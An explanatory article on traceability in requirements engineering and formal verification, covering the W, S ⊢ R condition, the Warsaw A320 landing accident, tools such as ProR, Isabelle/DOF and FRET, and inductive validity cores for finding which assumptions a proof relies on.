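# Traceability between informal requirements, formal specifications and stated assumptions

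## What are requirements, specifications and assumptions, and what connects them?

In software and systems engineering, traceability is the practice of recording where each statement in a design comes from. An engineer who writes a rule into a formal model links it to the sentence in the customer's document that it encodes, or to the physical fact that it assumes. The practice matters a great deal in formal verification, where engineers prove mathematically, usually with a computer checking the steps, that a program meets a precise description of what it should do. Such a proof doesn't show whether the description captures what people wanted, or whether the world behaves as the proof assumes. An auditor who did not write the model but must judge whether to rely on it can use the links to check both. The same problem arises in proposals to prove AI systems safe, because those proofs would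 rest on a formal description of the AI system's surroundings.

A requirement (R) is a statement of what people want to be true in the world once the system is running. A domain assumption (W) is a statement about how the world behaves whatever the system does. A specification (S) is a statement of what the machine must do, expressed only in terms of what it can sense and control. These distinctions come largely from the software consultant Michael Jackson and the computer scientist Pamela Zave. Zave recalls that they felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they better understood basic issues such as what it means to refine a requirement. Their framework reached its mature form in the 1997 paper "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering".

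### The machine and its environment

*The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) distinguishes the machine from its environment. The machine is the computer and software to be built. The environment is the part of the world that the machine will interact with, and where people will observe and judge its effects. For a lift controller, the environment includes the shaft, motor, doors, buttons and passengers.

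The machine and its environment interact only through what Jackson calls shared phenomena, which are events and states that belong to both. Switching on a lift's motor is a shared event that the machine controls. The state of a floor sensor is also shared, but the environment controls it. The height of the lift car is private to the environment because the machine has no direct access to it.

Customers mostly care about the private part. They want the car to stop at their floor, but the machine can only throw switches and read sensors. Facts about the equipment connect those actions to where the car stops. In Jackson's example, the sensor at a floor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below it, and the car rises another 8 inches after its motor is cut. So a machine that cuts the motor when the sensor comes on will leave the car a quarter of an inch below the floor. If brake wear lets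 the car coast for 12 inches, the same program, though still free of bugs, will leave it 3.75 inches too high.

Jackson classifies statements by grammatical mood. Domain assumptions are indicative because they describe what is the case, while requirements and specifications are optative because they express wishes. The wording alone may not show the mood. "The doors stay shut while the car moves" is a fact if a mechanical interlock holds them shut and a wish if the software has to do it, so somebody has to record the mood.

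Indicative statements also differ in how firmly they hold. Jackson points out that they must describe the environment as it will be after installation, when the new system may have changed traffic patterns or people's habits, so a wrong forecast produces a false assumption. *From Worlds to Machines*, by the requirements researcher Axel van Lamsweerde, makes a finer division, using an automatic car handbrake as its example. It distinguishes domain properties, which hold by natural law, from domain hypotheses, such as "handbrakes are never used below temperatures of –50°". It adds expectations, which prescribe behaviour for someone the machine cannot control; for example, the driver shall press the accelerator if he or she wants to start. An expectation may need to be supported by a written procedure and some training before anyone should rely on it.

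### Designations

A symbol in a formal model means nothing about the world until someone ties it to something that people can observe. Jackson and Zave call this tie a designation, and it pairs a formal term with an informal rule for recognising what the term refers to. For example, *Mother(x, y)* stands for "x is the genetic mother of y". If the rule were only "x is the mother of y", readers would have to guess whether adoptive mothers count. No recognition rule is perfect, and Jackson asks only that it be good enough for the world in which the system will operate. Some everyday words, such as "flight", fail even that test, because people disagree about whether a cancelled flight is a flight, or whether two planes can fly one shuttle service between them. He advises designating take-offs and landings, which observers can recognise reliably, and defining the other terms using them.

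A definition adds no claim about the world, so an auditor needs to watch for assumptions that look like definitions. In Jackson's warehouse example, "expected stock" is defined as the sum of all recorded movements of goods. "Actual stock" needs its own designation, the number of items on the shelves. Equating the two is a substantial assertion, because it assumes that there is no theft or evaporation. In the specification language Z, a definition and an assertion can look the same on the page, so a reader can easily mistake an assumption for a definition.

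Without designations, readers work out what a term means from the statements that use it. When a statement seems false, they reinterpret the term instead of challenging the statement. Jackson thinks that a missing designation for "valve shut" made it easy to build the misleading indicator at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The indicator showed whether current was reaching the valve's actuator, not whether the valve was shut. Even careful designations are somewhat imprecise, and a claim that a system meets its requirements can't be more accurate than the designations it relies on.

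### The condition W, S ⊢ R

One line connects the three kinds of statement:

W, S ⊢ R

The turnstile symbol ⊢ means that the right-hand side follows by logic from the left-hand side. If the world behaves as W describes, and a machine that satisfies S operates in it, then R will hold. (Jackson writes E where this line has W; other authors write K or D.)

Jackson insists that this is an entailment and not an implication. The implication "if W and S, then R" would be another claim about the environment, and it could be true for reasons nobody wrote down. For the entailment to hold, a reader must be able to get from W and S to R with no further knowledge of the environment. Any fact the reader has to supply is therefore an assumption that belongs in W. Van Lamsweerde, who calls this reasoning a satisfaction argument, adds that the statements in W and S must be consistent with one another. Otherwise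 the entailment is worthless, since anything follows from a contradiction.

A proof about a program covers only part of this. Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, separates four checks:

1. The program, on a particular computer, satisfies S.
2. S satisfies R, provided that the stated domain properties hold.
3. The engineers found and understood all the relevant requirements.
4. They found and understood all the relevant domain properties.

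Program verification performs the first check. Easterbrook regards it as entirely objective and automatable when S is precise enough and the properties of the program and computer are known. The second check is also deductive, so a proof tool can perform it once someone has formalised R and W. Deduction cannot settle the last two, because they compare a text with the world. In their lecture notes *A reference model for requirements engineering*, Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023) likewise distinguish proving things about a model, which takes mathematics, from showing that the model is correct, which takes evidence. They add that S becomes informal for systems built by machine learning, so even the first check is no longer purely formal.

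The evidence for W can also become out of date when the software hasn't changed. Easterbrook describes a door lock that opens on a valid password. The requirement that only authorised people get in depends on those people remembering their passwords and keeping them private. That may be true in an office, but in a care home where residents share passwords because they forget them, the requirement fails even though the same program still meets its specification.

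"A reference model for requirements and specifications" (Carl Gunter, Elsa Gunter, Jackson and Zave, 2000) adds the program, which W, S ⊢ R does not represent separately. The model has five parts: W, R, S, the program P, and the programming platform M on which P runs. P and M together must guarantee S, and S and W together must guarantee R. The programmer therefore has to show that S holds, and the requirements engineer uses S to show that R holds. M is also a body of assumptions, but about the computer. Engineers usually have better grounds for these than for the assumptions in W, because manufacturers build computers to behave as the programming manual describes, while parts of the world such as the weather were not built to fit a description.

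David Parnas and colleagues independently developed a related scheme called the four-variable model. Its variables are the environmental quantities that the system monitors, the environmental quantities that it controls, the inputs that the software reads and the outputs that it writes. The relation NAT describes what nature allows between monitored and controlled quantities, and REQ describes what people require between them. IN describes how sensors turn monitored quantities into inputs, OUT describes how actuators turn outputs into controlled quantities, and SOF describes how the software turns inputs into outputs. The software is acceptable if every behaviour that fits NAT, IN, SOF and OUT also fits REQ. In the terms above, NAT, IN and OUT belong to W, SOF corresponds to S, and REQ is R. The model records assumptions about sensors separately, in IN, which makes them harder to forget.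 Much still depends on which quantities the engineers choose to monitor, as the next example shows.

### Reverse thrust on landing

After touchdown a jet slows down partly by reversing the thrust of its engines. In the air the same action would be catastrophic, so designers lock the reversers until the aircraft is on the ground. Godfrey and colleagues set out a simplified version of the problem, which they credit to Jackson, in four statements:

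- **R:** reverse thrust is available if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway.
- **W1:** the aircraft is moving on the runway if and only if its wheels are turning.
- **W2:** the wheel sensors give pulses if and only if the wheels are turning.
- **S:** the software enables reverse thrust if and only if it receives pulses.

Reverse thrust is available exactly when there are pulses (S), there are pulses exactly when the wheels turn (W2), and the wheels turn exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway (W1). R follows from these three statements, so W, S ⊢ R is valid and any proof tool would accept it.

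Now let the runway be so wet that the aircraft aquaplanes, its tyres skidding on a film of water without turning.

| Situation | Moving on runway | Wheels turning | Pulses | Reverse enabled | S | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing on a dry runway | yes | yes | yes | yes | holds | holds |
| Cruising | no | no | no | no | holds | holds |
| Aquaplaning | yes | no | no | no | holds | **fails** |
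| Just after take-off, wheels still spinning | no | yes | yes | yes | holds | **fails** |

S holds in every row. Even a perfect implementation with a perfect proof prevents the pilot from using reverse thrust on a flooded runway, because W1 is false there. Godfrey and colleagues discuss only the aquaplaning case, but the last row follows from the same four statements and is arguably worse. W1 combines two claims, one in each direction, which fail under different conditions and with different consequences. An engineer using the four-variable model could overlook both by choosing wheel rotation as the monitored quantity, because the model would then contain no statement about whether the aircraft is moving.

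When the specification S and the assumptions W cannot be shown to entail the requirement R, Godfrey and colleagues list three remedies: strengthen S, strengthen W or weaken R. Strengthening W is the easiest and deserves the most suspicion. Suppose an engineer corrects W1 to "the wheels turn exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway, unless it is aquaplaning". The proof then fails. Adding the assumption "aircraft never aquaplane" restores the proof but doesn't change how any aircraft behaves. The assumption is legitimate only if someone makes it true, for instance by closing flooded runways.

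### The accident at Warsaw

The simplified classroom example is based on a real accident. On 14 September 1993 Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320 with 70 people on board, landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. A pilot and a passenger died. Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's official *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) describes a different logic from the one in the example.

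The reversers did not depend on wheel signals at all. Once the crew had selected them, they deployed only if the shock absorbers on both main landing legs were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each leg. The ground spoilers, panels on the wings that destroy lift, needed either that same compression or a wheel speed above 72 knots at both main legs. The wheel brakes depended on wheel speed alone. (On the brakes the commission's text is inconsistent. Its description of the system gives a threshold relative to a computed reference speed and rules out the 72-knot condition, while its narrative of the landing uses 72 knots.)

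The flight recorder gives the sequence:

| Time (UTC) | Distance from runway threshold | Ground speed | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:33:48 | 770 m | 170 knots | Right main leg touches down |
| 15:33:52 | 1,113 m | 164 knots | Crew sets reverser levers to full |
| 15:33:57 | 1,525 m | 154 knots | Left main leg touches down |
| 15:33:59 | 1,680 m | 148 knots | Spoilers fully out |
| 15:34:00 | 1,756 m | 144 knots | Reversers start to move |
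| 15:34:02 | 1,900 m | 132 knots | Full reverse thrust |
| 15:34:19 | 2,800 m | 72 knots | End of runway |

The aircraft's left leg touched down nine seconds and 755 metres after its right. The crew had heard warnings of windshear, a sudden change of wind along the flight path, and had added speed as their manual advised. The tailwind was about 18 knots, above the limit of 10. The right leg touched down at an airspeed of 151.5 knots, when the Main Commission would have expected about 130 for an aircraft of that weight, and the wings were still carrying much of the load. The left leg stayed up because the pilot had banked to the right to counter the crosswind. The commission concluded that lift did not fall far enough for the aircraft's weight to compress both shock absorbers until the speed had dropped to about 136 knots. At the average deceleration achieved, the aircraft would have needed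 roughly 310 metres more runway to stop.

For the reversers, the false assumption was that an aircraft moving on the runway has at least 6,300 kg on each main leg. The commission thought that aquaplaning also affected the rollout, probably from the beginning, and wheel speed governed both the brakes and the alternative condition for the spoilers. Van Lamsweerde writes only that the accident "might have resulted" from the belief that wheels turn whenever the plane moves on the runway. Godfrey and colleagues state outright that this belief was the cause, but on the commission's evidence they have the wrong sensor.

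Even after the correction, their example still shows a case where S held while R failed for several seconds. O'Reilly's textbook section *Reliability requirements* reports that the inquiry found no errors in the control system and that the braking software had operated according to its specification. The recorded times also fit the documented logic.

The commission gave the crew's decisions as the cause of the accident, since they continued a landing that they could still have abandoned, and listed the design of the braking systems among the things that affected their actions. It also found that the crew had no way to override the lock-out, and recommended that Airbus study an emergency override. Lufthansa's manual allowed crews to add up to 20 knots on approach in windshear, where the Airbus manual allowed 15, and Airbus warned against carrying the excess speed through to touchdown. The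 reverser logic relied on an assumption about how pilots land, and the airline's procedure conflicted with it. A recorded link between the two might have made the conflict visible to whoever wrote the procedure, although nothing in the commission's findings shows that it would have. Ladkin, in *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*, also translated the crew operating manual's account of the braking systems into a formal notation and found the account ambiguous and incomplete.

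### Wrong assumptions and missing ones

An auditor who examines W looks for wrong assumptions, which are written down but false, and missing assumptions, which the argument depends on but nobody wrote down. *The Requirements Iceberg and Various Icepicks Chipping at It*, a set of University of Waterloo teaching slides, similarly divides requirements errors into those where people misunderstood or misstated a situation and those where the requirements never mention it. The slides attribute 50–60% of software defects to the requirements phase and 10–20% to implementation. These are round teaching figures, but they suggest that a proof of the code alone can leave many defects untouched.

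A railway crossing example from Godfrey and colleagues shows how the two faults differ. R is that the gate is down whenever a train is in the crossing. S is that the machine starts to lower the gate when an approaching train is 200 metres away. R does not follow from S without two further assumptions: that the gate comes down within 10 seconds, and that trains travel at less than 20 metres per second (72 km/h). Trying to prove R from S exposes these missing assumptions, and once they are written down, an auditor can test them. If the timetable includes trains at 100 km/h, the speed assumption is false, and such a train covers the 200 metres in just over seven seconds, when the gate may still be coming down.

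Godfrey and colleagues ask what happens to a car that is already on the rails when the gate starts to fall. No statement in the example covers this case. The proof still succeeds because R refers only to trains and gates, so R can be true while a driver is trapped between the barriers. An auditor would notice the omission only by thinking of the car.

A wrong assumption can be hard to distinguish from a missing one. "The wheels turn exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway" is wrong because it omits a condition about water. In practice, it matters more whether the assumption is written down, so that an analyst can challenge it. Van Lamsweerde describes a method for doing this, in which the analyst negates the assumption and then looks for circumstances that would make the negation true. In his example, an automatic handbrake releases when engine speed rises, on the assumption that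 engine speed rises only when the driver presses the accelerator. Negating that assumption leads the analyst to the air conditioner, which also raises engine speed and could therefore release the brake on a hot day. Air conditioning seems unrelated to handbrakes, and the analyst finds the connection only because the assumption about engine speed was stated.

Where no such sentence exists, the search has no obvious end. Jackson observes that any general statement about the environment may have unlimited exceptions, because there is no limit to the considerations that might turn out to be relevant. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (Araújo, Araújo et al., 2025) found that the literature treats domain knowledge as key to good requirements but still lacks a systematic account of how to use it. A trace link needs something written at each end, so an auditor can follow one to a false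 assumption that was written down, but not to an assumption that nobody recorded.

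## How can an informal statement be linked to a formal clause?

The simplest trace link records only that two items belong together. An engineer can record such links in a traceability matrix, a table with requirements down the side and formal clauses along the top, by marking each cell where a requirement and a clause match. The matrix helps an auditor because an empty row means that no clause encodes that requirement. But a mark doesn't show whether the clause encodes all or only part of the requirement, why the engineer matched the two, or whether anyone has compared them since one of them changed. An auditor can check a link only if it records its type, its direction, the reasoning behind it and its current status.

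### Satisfaction arguments

*Advanced Traceability*, a chapter of the requirements engineering textbook by Elizabeth Hull, Ken Jackson and Jeremy Dick, describes how a defence contractor prepared for an audit by laying the requirements along one side of the office floor and the code along the other, then taping pieces of string between them. A traceability matrix is easier to handle but has similar faults. Most of its cells are empty, it keeps the links apart from the text of the requirements, and a reader needs several matrices to follow a requirement through several layers of design.

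The textbook's main example is a military vehicle that a driver must be able to deploy over "terrain type 4A". Three system requirements trace to this requirement: the vehicle sends power to all its wheels, has at least 25 cm of ground clearance and weighs no more than 1.5 tonnes. A reader who isn't an expert cannot tell whether these are enough. The textbook therefore puts a satisfaction argument between the two levels, explaining that this terrain is soft wet mud, which constrains weight, clearance and power delivery. An "and" on the argument shows that it needs all three system requirements.

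A fuller version adds the domain assumption that the terrain can support half a tonne per axle and the further requirement that the vehicle has three axles. The reader can then see where the 1.5 tonnes came from, and a designer who removes an axle can see that the limit must fall to one tonne. The reader can also see that the arithmetic works only if the axles share the load evenly, an assumption the textbook leaves out.

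Another example is a cooker that must boil 10 litres of water in four minutes. In the satisfaction argument, either a 3 kW electric plate or a gas ring with a suitable gas supply is enough. But a 3 kW plate delivers 720 kJ in four minutes, which would warm 10 litres by about 17°C. Boiling that much water from room temperature in that time would take about 14 kW. The textbook uses the cooker only to illustrate its notation, but the error shows why the "or" matters. Because the "or" means that the plate is enough by itself, a reader who does this sum can show that the argument is wrong. With bare links, the reader could not object, because the plate and the gas ring might have been meant to work together.

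A satisfaction argument can also rest on a calculation too large to write out. For a British railway project, engineers had to show that trains could run between Euston and Glasgow in at most 250 minutes, and their argument cited a numbered run of a timetabling model. If the line speeds change, the link shows which run they must repeat.

### A lift in Event-B

*A Method and Tool for Tracing Requirements into Specifications* (Hallerstede, Jastram and Ladenberger, 2012) extends this kind of tracing to formal models. It uses Event-B, a language in which an engineer describes a system as a set of variables and the events that change them. Each event has guards, conditions that must hold before it can happen. The engineer also states invariants, which must always hold, and proves that no event can break them. A tool called ProR stores the English statements and links them to the clauses of the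 model.

Their lift example begins with a glossary of phenomena such as "floor", "request" and "closed". Each entry is a designation in the sense of the previous section, and records whether the environment or the machine controls the phenomenon and whether the other side can see it. When an author puts a word in square brackets, ProR shows it in blue if the glossary contains it and in red if not.

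Next, the engineer labels every English statement. W marks a domain property, R a requirement that the engineer intends to prove formally, and N a requirement that will get only an informal argument. Q marks a specification element (the S in W, S ⊢ R), and U marks a design decision. The travel time between floors is labeled W because the controller can't change it, while the time allowed for serving a request is a requirement. The label also limits which phenomena a statement may mention. For instance, a specification element may mention only phenomena visible to both the machine and the environment.

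The engineer then writes the formal clauses and links them to the English:

| English statement | Formal clause | Link |
|---|---|---|
| **R-1:** the current floor is between the ground floor and the top floor | floor ∈ ground floor .. top floor | equivalence |
| **R-2:** the door is closed whenever the cage is moving | move ∈ {up, down} ⇒ door = closed | equivalence |
| **W-2:** the cage may be idle, moving up or moving down | move ∈ {up, down, idle} | equivalence |
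| **W-3:** the lift has N floors | card(floors) = N | equivalence |
| **W-4:** floor numbers start at 0 for the ground floor and end at N for the top floor | floors = 0 .. N | one-way |

An equivalence link is a claim that the sentence and the clause mean the same thing. The link for W-4 holds in only one direction because the sentence also identifies the ground and top floors, and the clause does not.

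The last two rows contradict each other, since the numbers from 0 to N make N + 1 floors. Hallerstede and colleagues found this mistake in the published lift description they took the example from. A prover given both clauses could "prove" any requirement. The researchers changed the range in W-4 to end at N − 1 and kept an evolution link to the old wording. A modeller who wasn't tracing might have corrected the formula and left the English wrong.

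Trying to prove R-2 exposes a different kind of gap. The proof fails until the event that starts the lift moving up has the guard "door = closed". That guard needs an English counterpart, so the engineer adds a new specification element, Q-4, and links the guard to Q-4 and Q-4 to R-2.

### Justification links and satisfaction bases

The links from the guard to Q-4 and on to R-2 are justification links, which record why an item is there. R-2 justifies Q-4, and Q-4 helps to realise R-2. A justification link is weaker than an equivalence link, because Q-4 alone doesn't imply R-2. A satisfaction base is a set of specification elements and domain properties that together imply a requirement. Hallerstede and colleagues want small bases, so that the justifications are as precise as possible. They estimate a base by noting which statements appear in a proof, though a tool can sometimes compute it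 for a formal proof.

They formalised only five of the eight requirements and domain properties that they list, because core Event-B has no notion of time. For N-2, which requires the lift to serve each request within a set time, they argue informally from four statements:

- **W-1:** the cage takes time t_f to travel one floor.
- **N-1:** at each floor served, the door opens for at least t_s.
- **U-1 and U-2:** the lift keeps going in one direction until it reaches the last floor or has no more requests that way.

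They calculate that with N floors, the lift takes at most (2N − 3)(t_s + t_f) to arrive. For ten floors, with five seconds for the open door and three seconds of travel, that is 136 seconds.

However, this satisfaction base is missing an assumption. N-1 gives a minimum time for the door to stay open, but the calculation uses it as a maximum. A passenger who holds the door can therefore make someone else wait longer than 136 seconds without violating any of the four statements. The link doesn't reveal this by itself, but it shows an auditor which four sentences to compare with the formula, which makes the missing assumption fairly easy to find.

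### Direction

When a formal clause doesn't exactly match its English sentence, whether it should be the stronger or the weaker of the two depends on whether it is an assumption or a requirement. A formal assumption must not claim more than the English domain property it encodes, while a formal requirement must not claim less than the English requirement.

If the modeller had encoded W-2 as "move ∈ {up, down}", the proofs would not cover an idle lift, although real lifts stand idle. If R-2 had been encoded for upward movement only, the proof would succeed for a lift that descends with its door open. The prover would accept both mistakes because it checks only the formulas. Making an assumption too weak or a requirement too strong does not harm correctness, though it may make extra work for the engineers. The auditor should therefore check whether the formula for an assumption is too strong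 and whether the formula for a requirement is too weak.

### Status after a change

ProR marks a link as "suspect" when someone creates it or edits the text at either end. An icon stays beside the link until someone reviews both ends and double-clicks the icon to remove it. Hallerstede and colleagues count a system description as consistent only when no suspect links remain, and they advise engineers to create only necessary links because each one takes time to review.

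The icon shows only that a text has changed. The tool cannot detect how carefully the reviewer read before double-clicking, and it does not mark a link as suspect when something changes in the world without a change to the text, such as when a lift's brakes wear.

Other tools link a claim to a formal proof and rerun the proof check. *ACCESS* (2024) describes software for assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. An argument in the case can cite a theorem in Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Whenever someone evaluates the case, the software sends the theorem's file to Isabelle and marks any errors. This catches a proof that no longer works, but a reader still has to decide whether the theorem supports the English claim that cites it.

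### Assumptions beside the requirements

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, starts from a different problem, which is that nobody remembers the reasons for a design years after it is finished. *Integrating Safety into System Engineering*, a chapter of her book *Engineering a Safer World*, describes intent specifications, which keep the assumptions and rationale next to the requirements they explain. An intent specification has seven hyperlinked levels, running from project management through the system's purpose and design down to its operation. Engineers need only a text editor that supports links. Formal models can appear at the architecture level, but the method doesn't depend on them.

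Her main example is TCAS, the equipment that warns airline pilots of a possible mid-air collision. One requirement is that TCAS must protect two aircraft closing horizontally at up to 1,200 knots. The assumption written beneath it is that commercial aircraft fly at up to 600 knots, so two can close at twice that speed. If faster aircraft enter service, engineers can see that they need to revise the figure. Leveson warns that without such notes, numbers become "gospel" and everyone is afraid to change them. Another requirement sets the traffic density that TCAS must handle, on the assumption that traffic might reach this density by 1990 and would then not exceed it for 20 years. Anyone who reads the requirement can therefore see that the forecast ran out around 2010.

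Some of these links lead to procedures for checking what happens in practice. Pilots must be able to switch TCAS to a mode that shows nearby traffic but gives no instructions to climb or descend. The designers assumed that pilots would use this mode on final approach to parallel runways, where aircraft fly close together on purpose. A link leads from this assumption to a procedure for auditing whether pilots use the mode as intended. The audit could reveal that the assumption has become false, whereas ProR would flag an edit to its wording.

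### Text and theorems in one document

Isabelle/DOF, an extension of Isabelle, puts informal text and formal proofs in the same document. An Isabelle file can already contain prose with references to definitions and theorems, and Isabelle checks those references. With DOF, a project can also define classes of text, such as "requirement" and "assumption", and specify how they may link to one another. *Mechanised Assurance Cases with Integrated Formal Methods in Isabelle* (2019) describes the result as a machine-checked document model with formal hyperlinks, and *Integration of Formal Proof into Unified Assurance Cases with Isabelle/SACM* (2020) lists certification documents among its intended uses.

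*Making Agile Development Processes fit for V-style Certification Procedures* (2019) shows how teams might divide the work. The people who write the requirements state the properties of a sensor in the shared document, and the verification team then has to prove them. Isabelle reports an error if someone deletes a theorem that the text cites, but not if someone weakens the theorem and keeps its name. ProR's cruder rule, which reacts to any edit, would be more useful in that case.

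### From structured English to logic

NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) narrows the gap between an informal requirement and its formula. The user rewrites each requirement in FRETISH, a restricted form of English with set places for the condition, component, timing and response. FRET translates this into temporal logic, which describes how things change over time. According to *Monitoring ROS2* (2022), the original sentence stays in a comments field, and a simulator and diagrams help the user check what the rewritten requirement means.

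Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *Plenty to FRET About*, used FRET on 146 requirements for a robot that helps people get dressed. One of them was that the robot must take corrective action "in a timely manner". In FRETISH it became:

*Upon corrective_action_required Robot shall within 30 seconds satisfy corrective_action_applied*

With c for "corrective action required" and a for "corrective action applied", FRET's formula is

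G((¬c ∧ X c) → X F[0,30] a) ∧ (c → F[0,30] a)

where G means "always", X "at the next step" and F[0,30] "at some point in the next 30 seconds". So whenever c becomes true, or if it is true at the start, a must follow within 30 seconds.

Formalizing the requirement in FRET meant choosing a number, which the tool could not supply. The 30 seconds came from an expert who had run dressing experiments in a laboratory. In a different requirement, "timely" became five time steps. The formula also doesn't require the robot to act again if its first correction doesn't help and c stays true, a case the English leaves open. "A high level of accuracy" became a probability of at least 0.9 that the robot detects a potential collision, which a robot that always reported a collision would satisfy.

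The 146 requirements produced 117 distinct FRETISH statements, because the researchers split some requirements and found that others came out the same. Two requirements came out the same when they shouldn't have. One required the robot to listen for the user's speech while giving audio feedback, and the other required it to stop the feedback when the user speaks. Both became a statement about stopping the feedback once the robot detects speech, which left out the duty to listen. Chakraborty and colleagues noticed because they had kept a link from every formal statement to its source, and they recommend keeping those links even where two requirements share a formula.

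### What a tool cannot prove

FRET can check whether a set of formulas conflict, and Isabelle can check whether one formula follows from others. Neither can check that a formula means the same as an English sentence, because a proof can only relate formulas to one another. The sentence has to be translated into a formula before a proof can use it, and the proof cannot check that translation either, whether an engineer, FRET or a language model produced it. Kamburjan and Stromberg (2019) write in *Tool Support for Validation of Formal System Models* that the adequacy of a model is not a mathematical property. Hallerstede and colleagues accept this about their own method, in which the reasoning always starts from an informal premise and ends at an informal conclusion.

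A mismatch between a requirement and its formula can go unnoticed even in a published example. *Validation-Driven Development* (Stock, Mashkoor and Egyed, 2023) attaches a runnable check to each requirement, so that engineers can see when a change to the model breaks it. The paper illustrates this with a lift whose floor level "will eventually equal 2", and encodes the requirement as FG(x = 1). In standard notation, that formula means that x eventually becomes 1 and stays 1 forever. If x is the floor, a lift that goes to floor 1 and stays there passes the check without visiting floor 2. Rerunning the check would not expose the error, but a reader who sees the requirement beside the formula can find it quickly.

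A good link pairs a sentence with a clause and includes a definite claim about how they relate, so the auditor can answer a small question instead of having to understand a whole model. The auditor must still be able to read the formula, and the link must cover every relevant source, which can be hard in practice. Kamburjan and Stromberg's tool supports work on a model of German railway operations, where a public rulebook, the requirements for the station's signalling equipment and internal announcements each give part of the rules for a train's departure. The tool links the rulebooks and the model's code in both directions.

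Some of that code, such as the part that models the physics of a moving train, has no source in any rulebook. Kamburjan and Stromberg want modellers to keep it separate from code that follows a rule, because an error in the rule-based code may point to a fault in the railway's procedures, while an error in the rest is the modeller's own mistake. The unlinked code is also a good place for an auditor to look for assumptions that nobody has written down in English.

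## Can a proof report which assumptions it used?

An engineer who draws trace links by hand has to judge which clauses a requirement depends on. A tool that has proved the requirement has already found a set of clauses that is enough, and could in principle report that set as a satisfaction base, but most tools don't. A model checker, a program that automatically checks every behaviour a model allows, produces a counterexample when a property fails, but usually reports only success when the property holds.

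### Inductive validity cores

Ghassabani, Gacek and Whalen (2016), in *Efficient Generation of Inductive Validity Cores for Safety Properties*, describe how to use a successful proof to find a part of the model that is enough to prove the property. They treat a model as a pair (I, T), where I describes the possible starting states and T describes how the system can move from one state to the next. T is a list of clauses joined by "and", and (I, T) ⊢ P means that property P holds in every state the system can reach. An inductive validity core for P is a subset S of T for which (I, S) ⊢ P. The core is minimal if no proper subset of S is also a core.

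Removing a clause can only give the system more freedom, so a clause that is needed when many others are present is still needed when fewer remain. A minimal core therefore takes only one pass through the model:

1. Start with all the clauses in T.
2. Pick a clause and try to prove P without it.
3. If the proof succeeds, discard the clause. Otherwise keep it.
4. Repeat until every clause has had its turn.

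This brute-force algorithm is slow because a model with 300 clauses needs 300 proof attempts. Some attempts may never finish, since no algorithm can decide in every case whether a proof exists.

The faster method reuses the proof that the model checker already found. Model checkers of this type use a solver, a program that decides whether a set of formulas can all be true together. To show that some clauses imply P, the checker gives the solver those clauses and "not P", and the solver finds that they conflict. Many solvers can report which formulas caused the conflict, and the proof doesn't need any clause outside that set.

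Proofs about systems that run over time often need lemmas too, which are extra facts the checker discovers during the proof. An unnecessary lemma can add unnecessary clauses to the core, so the method discards spare lemmas before using the solver to compute the core. The core may still not be minimal, because the method doesn't look for new lemmas that might lead to a smaller one.

The paper's first example is a filter with three clauses, where the previous value of y counts as 0 at the first step:

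- a = f(x, previous y)
- b = the absolute value of a
- y = b + previous y

The property is y ≥ 0. Since y starts at 0 and each step adds an absolute value, y can never become negative, whatever f does. The minimal core therefore contains only the second and third clauses. Static slicing, an older technique that follows dependencies between variables, would keep all three because y depends on b, b on a, and a on f. An auditor who sees the core can ignore any assumptions inside f when judging this property. But the proof gives no assurance about what f computes, so if the customer cares about that, somebody needs to state another property.

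Ghassabani and colleagues built their method into the JKind model checker and tested it on 476 models whose properties were true. Finding a core added an average of 17% to the proof time with the Z3 solver and 52% with the Yices solver. The brute-force algorithm hit a one-hour limit on 19 models. The fast method's cores were on average about 21% larger than minimal ones, although the worst was more than eight times as large. Static slices were about five times the size of the cores.

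JKind also lets users choose which clauses to report on, and it treats the rest as part of every core. An auditor therefore needs to know which clauses the user left out, because the proof may rely on them even though JKind doesn't list them.

### When there is more than one core

A property can have several minimal cores. In the paper's smallest example, a and b are both true at the start. One clause of T keeps a true at every step, and another keeps b true. The property is "a or b". Either clause is enough to prove the property by itself, so each forms a minimal core, and the brute-force algorithm returns whichever one it tries to remove last.

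Here the requirement's row in the traceability matrix could correctly have a mark under the first clause or under the second, so two engineers could produce different matrices without either making a mistake. Requirements engineers often talk about "the" traceability matrix, as though each requirement had only one correct row.

Ghassabani and colleagues compared cores from 13 combinations of solver and algorithm to see how often this happens. They used the Jaccard distance, which is 0 for identical sets and 1 for sets with nothing in common. The average distance was 0.026, but the largest was 0.878. The comparison could have missed cores that none of the 13 combinations found.

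*Complete Traceability for Requirements in Satisfaction Arguments* (Murugesan et al., 2016) proposes finding all the minimal cores. *Inductive Validity Cores for Formal Verification*, a poster by the University of Minnesota's Critical Systems Group, then sorts the clauses into three groups. *Inductive Validity Cores* (Ghassabani, 2018) illustrates the idea with a switch that turns on a device when an aircraft descends below a threshold height. In the model, the switch has two altimeters and turns the device on if either reads below the threshold. The property requires only that the device is on if both read below the threshold and nobody has inhibited the switch.

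| Group | Definition | Examples in the altitude switch |
|---|---|---|
| Must | in every minimal core | the clause that combines the two comparisons; the clause that sets the device on or off |
| May | in some minimal cores but not all | the clause comparing altimeter 1 with the threshold; the same for altimeter 2 |
| Irrelevant | in no minimal core | the clauses comparing the altimeters with the higher switch-off threshold |

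If an assumption in the "must" group is false, every core contains a false clause and none of the proofs applies to the real system. A "may" assumption can be false without harm, as long as some other core consists entirely of true clauses. So an auditor only has to confirm the clauses in one core, and can choose the core that is easiest to check. Ghassabani notes that an empty "must" group may indicate fault tolerance, because the system meets the requirement in more than one way. But the model might omit a shared weakness. For example, two altimeter clauses can look independent even though both altimeters run off the same power supply.

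A simpler test would remove each clause from the full model in turn and record which removals break the proof. This finds only the "must" group. In the "a or b" example, it would miss both clauses, because the proof fails only when both are removed. For 290 of the models in Ghassabani's benchmarks, the "must" clauses alone were not enough to prove the property, so a matrix that listed only those clauses would give an incomplete satisfaction argument.

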